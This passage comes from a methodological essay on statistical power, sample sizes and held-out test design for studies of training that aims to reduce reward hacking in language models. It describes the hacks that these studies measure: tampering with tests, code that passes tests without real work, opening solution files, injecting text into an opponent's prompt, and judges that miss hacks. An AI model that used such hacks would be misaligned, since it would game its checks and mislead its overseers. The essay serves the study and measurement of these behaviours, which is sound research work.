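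Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, consider a study that compares responses to two groups of faces, with eight faces in all. Suppose differences between faces account for 30% of the variance and the true effect is half a standard deviation, which psychologists call medium. Their formula then gives a maximum power of about 20%, however many people take part. They suspect that many researchers consider only the number of participants, and they cite a review of one field in which studies averaged 80 participants but only 12 stimuli.

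Their rules for improving a study also apply to exploit suites. If the two sources of variance are similar in size, adding to the smaller sample usually helps more. For example, adding ten exploits to a suite of ten will help more than adding ten runs to 300. If one source varies much more than the other, a study should sample it more heavily, which is why a study with three runs per method should add runs before exploits.

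Repeating rollouts also reduces uncertainty only up to a point. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) had 16 models attempt 99 programming problems five times per prompt. In about 80% of cases, a model either solved a problem on all five attempts or failed on all five, so repetition had little randomness to average out. Compared with a single attempt per problem, unlimited repetition would narrow a confidence interval for performance on new problems by only 14% for the median model and by at most 23% for any model. The models ran at a low temperature, which makes answers less random, so repetition could help more in other conditions.

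### How many runs can show that breakouts are less common

A claim about a method on a fixed set of exploits doesn't need a large suite, because the exploits aren't a sample from a larger population, but it still needs enough training runs. If hacking occurs in 80% of untreated runs and 20% of treated ones, the usual normal approximation for comparing two proportions gives about ten runs per group for 80% power.

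Fisher's exact test requires slightly more runs. To calculate its power, a researcher lists every possible pair of breakout counts, finds the pairs with a p-value below 0.05, and adds up their probabilities. For breakout rates of 80% and 20%, power is 64% with 10 runs per method, 73% with 11, and 81% with 12. The test is stricter because counts are whole numbers, which usually keeps its actual false-alarm rate well below 5%.

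Detecting smaller differences takes far more runs. Distinguishing a 40% breakout rate from 20% requires about 82 runs per method, even by the normal approximation. But if every untreated run breaks out and the method lowers the rate to 40%, ten runs per method give 83% power.

Wong and colleagues' comparison of hard and easy training problems had less power. If the true breakout rates were the 100% and 60% they observed, a study of that size would reach significance only 37% of the time. A real effect of this size could therefore easily produce their p-value of 0.09, so that result is only weak evidence against one.

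When the outcome is an average score, the number of runs per method is about

16 × (b/Δ)²,

where Δ is the difference to detect. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, applies this calculation to ordinary performance gains. With a standard deviation of about 5 points between runs, a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per method, a 3-point gain 44 and a 2-point gain about 99. If hacking rates have a standard deviation of 30 points between runs, detecting a 30-point fall also takes about 16 runs, and a 15-point fall takes about 63.

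A few runs can be enough when the difference between conditions is large compared with the variation within each. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether training a model on documents that present reward hacking as acceptable would stop it from becoming misaligned in other ways once it learned to hack. The documents seemed to increase misalignment instead. Four runs with them had misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, while five runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

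The two ranges don't overlap, so of the 126 ways to divide the nine runs into groups of four and five, only the actual division produces a difference this large. An exact permutation test therefore gives a p-value of 1/126, or about 0.008. The test treats each run as one observation, so the result supports a claim about the training method. It doesn't show that the claim holds for other kinds of exploit, because the environment had only two known hacks.

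### Dividing a budget between exploits and runs

Suppose that adding an exploit costs e and a training run costs r. A study with k exploits and n runs for each of two methods costs ek + 2rn. At the best split, the last dollar spent on exploits should reduce the variance as much as the last dollar spent on runs. A dollar buys 1/e exploits and lowers the variance by τ²/(ek²). Spent on runs, it lowers the variance by b²/(rn²). Setting these equal gives

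k/n = (τ/b) × √(r/e).

A study needs more exploits if the effect varies more between exploits, and more runs if it varies more between runs. The best ratio of exploits to runs changes only with the square root of the relative resources they require, so if each exploit takes four times the resources, the ratio halves.

For example, suppose each exploit uses as much of the budget as ten runs, and the whole budget would cover 200 runs. If τ is 21 points and b is 30, the best number of exploits is about 0.22 times the number of runs per method.

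| Exploits | Runs per method | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75 | 10.6 points |
| 10 | 50 | 8.9 points |
| 15 | 25 | 10.1 points |
| 19 | 5 | 19.6 points |

The exact split has little effect on the result until one side becomes very small. However, the standard error understates the disadvantage of using only five exploits, because so small a sample also gives a poor estimate of τ. When two splits look about equally good, the one with more exploits is safer.

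*The Implementation Lottery* (2026) uses a version of this rule to plan tests of research ideas, where researchers choose between writing more programs to implement an idea and running each program with more seeds. In both cases, researchers need estimates of the variances, which could come from a pilot study or earlier published results.

The number of rollouts follows a similar rule. If rollouts were the only cost, the best plan for estimating an average rate would be one rollout per exploit on as many exploits as possible, as *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) proves for repeated samples in general. But exploits are expensive to build, so it makes sense to use each one several times. In the formula that Zhou and colleagues use, the best number of rollouts per exploit is

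√(rollout variance × exploit cost / (exploit variance × rollout cost)).

Suppose the average hacking rate is 50%, with a standard deviation of 30 points between exploits, and adding an exploit costs as much as 10,000 rollouts. Then it is best to sample about 133 rollouts per exploit. Sampling thousands would waste money that could pay for new exploits or training runs.

### Why significant results from weak studies exaggerate

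Low power can hide real effects, and it also means that a significant estimate is usually too large, because only an unusually large estimate can reach significance. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call the average size of significant estimates divided by the true effect the exaggeration ratio. The ratio is only 1.12 at 80% power, but exaggeration starts to become a problem when power falls below 50%.

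In one example, a survey found that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter as their first child. The difference was statistically significant, with a standard error of 3.3 points, but research on birth ratios suggests any true difference is probably well under one point. Even if it were a full point, significant results from a survey of this size would on average be eight times too large, and 19% would have the wrong sign.

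The same calculation works for a five-exploit suite with a true fall of 15 points, treating the standard errors as known:

| Runs per method | Smallest significant change | Average significant change | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 points | 63 points | 4.2 |
| 10 | 32 points | 40 points | 2.7 |

With three runs per method, about 6% of significant results would also point the wrong way, suggesting that the method increased hacking.

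Rechecking with new variants makes exaggerated results more common. With ten runs per method, a variant that truly produces a 15-point fall has about a 15% chance of showing a significant fall. If a team tests ten such variants independently, there is an 80% chance that at least one shows a significant fall, and the largest of the ten measured falls averages about 40 points. Sharing one set of baseline runs among the variants would lower that 80% chance, but the fall the team reports would still usually be too large.

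Correcting for multiple tests reduces false alarms, but it exaggerates the significant estimates even more because it raises the threshold for significance. With a Bonferroni correction for ten variants, a change has to be at least 46 points to be significant, which is three times the true effect.

The ratio depends on the true effect, which nobody knows. Gelman and Carlin recommend choosing a plausible value from outside the study, because an estimate from the same noisy data would already be exaggerated. *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool* (2025) notes that Gelman later described these calculations as mainly rhetorical and not a method he would use in practice. They are still useful for planning, because researchers can try several plausible effects and check whether the study could measure any of them.

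### Claims that there is no difference

Low statistical power makes it too easy to claim that there is no difference. *Steering RL Training* looked for interventions after which hacking was not significantly higher than in a baseline model trained without the flaw. A method can meet this criterion because it prevents hacking or because the test is too weak to detect the hacking that remains.

In the earlier example, one breakout in three runs against a clean baseline gave a t-statistic of exactly 1, and it would be 1 whether that run hacked in 10% of attempts or in all of them. Even if two of the three runs break out and hack at the same rate, the p-value is about 0.12, so a method that fails in most runs could count as a success.

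The study's test counted problems instead of runs, which gave it enough power to detect a breakout. Counting runs would correct the statistics but reduce that power, so a method would more easily count as successful under the same rule.

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend equivalence testing for claims of no meaningful difference. Researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant, and test whether the data rule out larger differences in either direction. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. A small, noisy study has a wide interval, so it fails this test, though it would have passed if a non-significant difference were enough.

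For anti-hacking training, only one direction matters, because nobody objects if a method hacks less than the clean baseline. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, notes that researchers can then test against the upper margin alone. Suppose a team decides in advance that it will tolerate up to 10 points more hacking than in the baseline, which never hacks. Its three runs have hacking rates of 0%, 0% and 12%. The average is 4% and the standard error is 4 points, so the result is not significantly above zero. But the upper end of the 90% interval is

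4 + 2.92 × 4 = 15.7 points,

which is beyond the margin. The data can't rule out an unacceptable amount of hacking, so the result is inconclusive.

Now suppose the team does ten runs with the same average and standard deviation (6.9 points). The standard error falls to 2.2 points, and the upper end of the interval becomes 4 + 1.83 × 2.2, or 8.0 points. The team can then conclude that the method's average hacking rate on these exploits is less than 10 points above the baseline.

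The team has to choose the margin before seeing the results. Otherwise, it could look at the first interval and decide that 16 points was acceptable. The margin should reflect how much hacking would matter in practice. Researchers may reasonably disagree about that, so Tomek and colleagues advise stating the margin prominently and justifying it.

When each run either stays clean or breaks out into hacking, testing whether the breakout rate is below a set limit is safer than using a t-test. To show with 95% confidence that hacking breaks out in less than 20% of runs, a team needs 14 runs if all stay clean, or 22 if one breaks out. Showing that the rate is very low takes many more runs. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) reports 50 training seeds per variant, and even an outcome that occurred in none of the 50 would have a 95% interval reaching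 7.1%.

Claims about unseen exploits need more exploits as well. If a method's excess hacking over the baseline truly averages zero but varies by 21 points between exploits, showing that the average is below 10 points with 80% power takes about 29 exploits, before accounting for random variation between runs. Showing that two methods work equally well also takes many runs. With a standard deviation of 30 points between runs, Lakens's sample sizes imply 70 runs of each method to show that their averages are within 15 points of each other.

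Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models they tested, whereas Jose and Stastny found that it kept models that had learned to hack from becoming more broadly misaligned. Both results may be right, since the two studies used different models and environments. But the first study may also have been too small to detect a benefit.

A low hacking rate can also be misleading when the model has learned too little. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a small study of another anti-hacking method, observed no hacking in some runs but cautioned that “an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack.” Studies that run an equivalence test on hacking should therefore also test whether the model can still do the task.

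### Matching the claim to the evidence

Researchers can often fix an overstated claim by changing a few words. The numbers below are examples based on the variances used above, not universal minimums.

| Claim | What the test must sample | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| “These trained models hack less on these exploits” | New rollouts | One model per method and about 100 rollouts per exploit, enough to detect a large fall |
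| “This method reduces hacking on these exploits” | New training runs | About 12 runs per method if breakouts fall from 80% to 20%, with each run counted as one observation |
| “This method reduces hacking on unseen exploits of this kind” | New training runs and new exploits | About 17 independent exploit types and 30 runs per method for an average fall of 26 points, or 32 types and 130 runs for 15 points |

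The words "of this kind" limit the third claim to exploits that resemble the sample. Thirty ways of tampering with programming tests could support a claim about test tampering, but they would provide little evidence about flattery or invented facts. All three rows also assume that researchers did not use the results to choose or improve the method.

Wong and colleagues have enough runs to make the second claim about their largest effects. Some of their design principles work in more than one of their three environments, but three is too few to estimate an average effect on new exploits.

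One objection is that the samples in the third row are too large for early research. If every project had to train hundreds of models before publishing, researchers would test far fewer ideas, and small teams might be unable to work on the problem. *Sample Size Justification*, a chapter on research methods, lists resource constraints among six approaches to justifying a sample size.

A small study can still be useful if it makes a narrower claim, such as that a method is worth testing further or that it sometimes fails. One clear failure is enough to show the latter. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* takes this approach. Most of its results come from single seeds, and it lists what they do not establish, including whether hacking would return with longer training.

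Even one extra run can prevent a mistake. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports that training one more control model forced the team to abandon five conclusions it had already written down. The paper estimates that detecting its largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power would take about 11 runs per method. Teams that can't do that many could publish their results for each run and exploit, so that others can combine them with data from similar studies.

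## Test designs that limit the damage from reuse

A team that wants to claim generalization needs a final test that none of its earlier choices could have influenced. In the earlier example, a team picked the best of 20 variants that all had a true hacking rate of 50%, using five exploits and three training runs per variant. The rate it would report on average depends on whether it retrains the winner, tests it on new exploits, or does both:

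| Training runs in the final test | Exploits in the final test | Average reported hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 15% |
| Original | New | 20% |
| New | Original | 45.5% |
| New | New | 50% |

Using new exploits alone corrects little of the error. Breakouts in this example affect every exploit, so the winner's three lucky runs look good on new exploits too. Using new runs alone corrects most of the error, leaving only the overfitting to the suite.

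The simpler step is to retrain the winner with the same settings and new seeds, then report every new run. In the December 2025 study of test overwriting, training runs with a probe cost about $60 each, so ten would cost about $600. Larger models cost far more to train.

Promising results often weaken or disappear on fresh tests. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts. In preliminary experiments on other tasks, an agent cheated in two of three runs, but in none of three when the prompt told it to log its experiments. In the main study, all agents kept logs, and the researchers also asked some of them to judge the validity of each experiment. Those agents cheated in 40 of 71 runs, compared with 35 of 63 without the request. This was not an exact repeat, because both the tasks and the instruction had changed, but the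 first result was already weak evidence, with a p-value of 0.4 on Fisher's test.

### Sealing part of the suite

To have new exploits for the final test, a team can split its exploit types into a development suite and a sealed suite before development starts. It uses the development suite as often as it likes and opens the sealed suite only once, after finalizing the method. No earlier choice used the sealed exploits, so the final result contains no suite overfitting.

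The team has to divide the suite by exploit type, not by task. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) show how much an easier division can inflate a method's score. They combined existing records of hacking and honest behavior, then trained a small language model to tell the two apart. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.997 on new examples from the data sources it had trained on, but averaged 0.895 on sources left out of training.

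Sealing some exploits until the final test reduces statistical power. The 13 held-out types in EleutherAI's testbed could be split into seven for development and six for the final test. The smallest detectable fall in hacking would then rise from 18 points to about 30, assuming the 21-point standard deviation between exploits used earlier and ignoring variation between training runs. The chance of detecting a true 15-point fall would drop from about 66% to 30%. A sign test on 13 types can give a significant result even if hacking rises on two of them, but with six types hacking must fall on all of them.

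A team could instead seal ten types and develop on three. It could then detect a fall of 21 points, but it would have much less evidence for choosing a variant.

Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, used this kind of design to study how to choose training settings for image classifiers. Zaveri developed a selection rule on two collections of images, froze it, and only then tested it on two others. The rule picked settings partly by how well they worked on kinds of images left out of training, so its choices were guaranteed to score at least as well on that measure as the standard method's. On 14 new kinds of images, however, the rule did better than the standard method on five and worse on nine. The average gain was 0.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 0.7-point loss to a 1.0-point gain.

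Zaveri retrained the selected models from scratch with five seeds but did not treat the 70 results as independent, because extra seeds add no new kinds of images.

Results can depend heavily on whether the final test is kept separate. According to *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), researchers had reported gains on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with misleading colors. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that most of these gains disappeared when researchers no longer used the test environment to choose settings.

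A sealed suite can serve as a held-out test only once for each line of development. If a team revises its method after a disappointing result, the suite's six exploit types become development exploits, and the next claim needs new ones. The same can happen across a field. If ten teams each open a shared suite once and publish their results, later teams will build on the methods that did well on it.

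### Leaving out one exploit type at a time

Leave-one-type-out testing uses every exploit type for both development and testing, whereas a single split uses each type for only one. With 13 types, researchers run 13 rounds. In each round, they set one type aside, tune their method on the other 12, and measure the chosen variant's hacking rate on the type they set aside. The final estimate is the average of the 13 rates.

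The team has to repeat all its tuning in every round. If it first chooses the penalty and the monitor's instructions using all 13 types, those settings already suit each type it later leaves out.

Varma and Simon measured the effect of this mistake on simulated genetic data in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* (2006). Each dataset had 40 samples in two classes and 6,000 random measurements unrelated to the classes, so every classifier had a true error rate of 50%. They tried many settings, tested each on samples left out of training, and took the lowest error as their estimate. That estimate was below 30% in 18.5% of datasets for one type of classifier and in 38% for another. When they repeated the tuning inside each round of cross-validation, the estimates were almost unbiased.

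If the exploits are used only for testing, a team can repeat the selection without new training because it already has every variant's hacking rate on every exploit type. It can pick the winner on 12 types and look up that variant's rate on the thirteenth. This removes only suite overfitting, so in the 20-variant example the procedure would still report about 20% instead of 50%. Removing the remaining error requires fresh runs of each round's winner.

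The cost rises sharply if the other 12 types also supply training environments, because the team must retrain every variant in every round. Suppose the team compares ten variants with three runs each, then trains the winner ten more times. One split takes 40 runs, or $2,400 at $60 per run, while 13 rounds take 520 runs, or about $31,000. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* also warns that this approach becomes extremely expensive when it has to include choosing between methods as well as choosing their settings.

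Another difficulty is that a researcher who has read about an exploit in one round can't forget it when the team leaves that exploit out in the next. The design therefore suits choices that a program can make by a fixed rule. AI agents could also do the tuning if each round started with a new agent that had no record of the other rounds.

Quan and colleagues used a similar rotation for their hack detector, leaving out each of six data sources in turn and training with three seeds each time. They did not use the left-out source for training or for choosing thresholds and checkpoints. The average score rose from 0.859 before training to 0.895 after. But the change ranged from a gain of 0.239 on one source to a loss of 0.140 on another, so a team with a single sealed source could have reported a large improvement or a serious failure. A t interval for the average change across the six sources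 runs from a loss of 0.09 to a gain of 0.16.

### Fixing the plan and logging every recheck

Even with a single sealed test, a team can make many choices after seeing the results, such as which checkpoint to report or which environments to exclude. It can prevent this by writing a plan before the test. The plan should specify the method, the number of runs, what counts as a hack, the main measure, the threshold for success, the rules for excluding broken environments and the number of rechecks.

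Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before seeing the results. Zaveri fixed the selection rule before the final test but notes that this was not a public preregistration, so readers have to trust the stated order of events. After that test, Zaveri compared nine alternatives with the standard method and labeled this analysis exploratory. A team that preregisters can also run exploratory analyses, as long as it does not present their results as planned.

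Limiting the number of rechecks does not make a small suite safe. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz let methods use test-domain data to choose settings, they allowed each method 20 tries, the same number as in the 20-variant example.

Teams should also publish a log of every recheck that records the variant, its seeds, whether the researchers saw only an average or also read rollouts, and what they changed next. The log lets readers estimate how large the bias might be, though it does not reduce it. Keeping a log takes almost no computing, but readers have to trust that it is complete.

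A recheck can be easy to overlook when the source is still kept out of training. After their detector did worse on School of Reward Hacks, one of the six sources, Quan and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on that case. The score rose by about 0.018, which was not statistically significant. They again kept the source out of training, but the second test was a recheck because they chose the experiment based on the earlier result. They appropriately present it as a case study.

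### Letting an outside party hold the suite

An outside party can hold the exploits, test the models and return only an average score or a pass/fail result. Developers then don't see the failed rollouts, so they cannot write monitor rules for the specific exploits in them. The outside party can also keep its own log of rechecks, which makes their number easier to verify.

Under the earlier worst-case formula, reusing a suite can do more damage when the test reports more detail. For 13 exploits, an unused suite could understate hacking by up to 34 points at 95% confidence. If the team sees one result and then revises its method, the limit for the next test rises to 38 points if the result was pass-or-fail, 47 if it was an average of 13 yes-or-no verdicts, and 68 if it gave a separate verdict for each exploit.

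Thaman gives a cost of $5 to $50 per attempt with frontier models, so 100 attempts at each of 13 exploit types would cost between $6,500 and $65,000 for a single trained model. Cutting this to ten attempts per type would reduce the cost to a tenth. If hacking rates average 50%, with a standard deviation of 30 points between exploits, the cut would raise the standard error of the model's average rate only from 8.4 to 9.0 points.

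The holder also needs access to the trained models, which a company may be reluctant to give. If the holder runs the tests on the company's servers instead, the company can see the test prompts.

### How many exploits the newer collections add

Every design above works better with more exploits, and several recent collections seem large enough to help. The last column of the table roughly estimates how many independent exploits each collection would add to a test of anti-hacking training.

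| Collection | Size | Independent exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal Wrench (Bercovich and colleagues) | 331 environments | Perhaps 20 to 80 |
| *Hack-Verifiable Environments* | 21 text games | About 8 |
| BAITBENCH (Prasad and colleagues) | 180 runs per agent | 3 |
| RH-Detect (Quan and colleagues) | 92,761 records from 11 datasets | None |

Bercovich and colleagues built Terminal Wrench by screening 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks, using a prompt that told models to look for ways around the tests. The flaws are in the individual tasks rather than in the software that runs them all, so a single exploit is less likely to work on every task. But the researchers sorted the hacks into only 11 overlapping categories, and 62% of recorded hacks involved code that passed the tests without doing any real work. If results in every pair of environments had a correlation of 0.05, Terminal Wrench's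 331 environments would provide about as much information as 19 independent ones, or about 77 if the correlation were 0.01.

Models found these hacks when told to look for them, so a weaker model, or one without such a prompt, might find few. The researchers' judge also missed some hacks. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest attempts, it caught 82% of hacks when it could read the model's reasoning, but 44% when it could see only the model's actions.

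*Hack-Verifiable Environments* avoids this problem because its software records exactly when a model uses a planted hack. In 13 games, the model can open a file containing the solution. In eight two-player games, it can read its opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent sees. Five games have their own bugs, such as a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that lets players put a larger disk on a smaller one. This gives eight distinct exploits, counting each of the three file hacks once and the five bugs separately.

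The results suggest that these exploits differ. GPT-5.4 never opened a solution file but exploited bugs in 28% of trials. Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited bugs in 8% of trials and read its opponent's instructions in 34%. However, the game files contain clues to every hack, so a method that merely discouraged models from exploring files could appear to prevent many of the hacks.

BAITBENCH generates new data for each run but has only three kinds of shortcut. In the first, records from the same person or device appear in both the training and test data, so an agent can look up part of the answer. In the second, the test data contain near-copies of training examples. In the third, the labels are random, so an agent can beat chance only by fitting the public test labels.

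Agents cheated in 82.5%, 72.5% and 16.3% of these runs, respectively. Prasad and colleagues report an overall rate of 57.1%, with a 95% interval of 2.6 points either way. Treating the three shortcuts as the sample would widen the interval to about 89 points either way, which covers every possible rate. Still, these shortcuts are in the data rather than the scoring program, so they could add variety to a suite made up mostly of test tampering.

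RH-Detect contains records of past behavior, not environments where a newly trained model could hack, so it adds no exploits. It can help researchers choose a monitor before training, but it can't measure whether training with that monitor reduces hacking.

Together with EleutherAI's 26 types, these collections might supply the roughly 32 independent exploits needed, by the earlier calculation, to detect a 15-point fall. But some exploits appear in more than one collection, and few models may be able to attempt all the tasks. A small model such as Qwen3-4B would probably struggle with many of the terminal tasks.

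Generating exploits with a language model is faster than building them by hand, but the exploits may resemble one another. In a later study, EleutherAI produced 1,200 coding problems with 26 exploit types, using language models to write the hints that reveal each flaw. It discarded two types because their problems were usually poor, and split the rest into 14 for training and ten for testing. The researchers acknowledged that the two groups were still "highly aligned in style, format and genre." A model that had learned only to ignore that style of hint might therefore appear to resist all ten new exploit types.

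### How suites lose their value

Public exploits can leak into training data. Thaman plans to put some of the scoring code and hidden test data behind an access agreement. Quan and colleagues distribute 1,473 sensitive responses in encrypted form, as the original source requires. These measures make accidental exposure less likely, but they can't prevent someone with access from sharing the contents.

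A sealed suite becomes less useful over time even if nobody leaks it. A stronger model may find one trick that works on several exploits, and Thaman warns that future models may invent hacks that the benchmark's detection rules miss. Other exploits may stop being useful because newer models no longer try them, even without anti-hacking training. Testing an untreated model alongside each treated one would reveal that problem, but it would require more runs.

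Secrecy also makes mistakes in a suite harder to find. In later versions of its dataset, EleutherAI reduced the number of false hacks that weak tests had caused. A developer could not have noticed this problem if an outside party had held the suite and reported only an average score.

The holder can reduce this risk by checking a sample of rollouts by hand, without knowing which method produced them, and correcting errors according to rules set in advance. It can also publish the exploits and rollouts after the final test so that others can look for mistakes. Researchers can then add those exploits to a development suite, but the next sealed test will need new ones.
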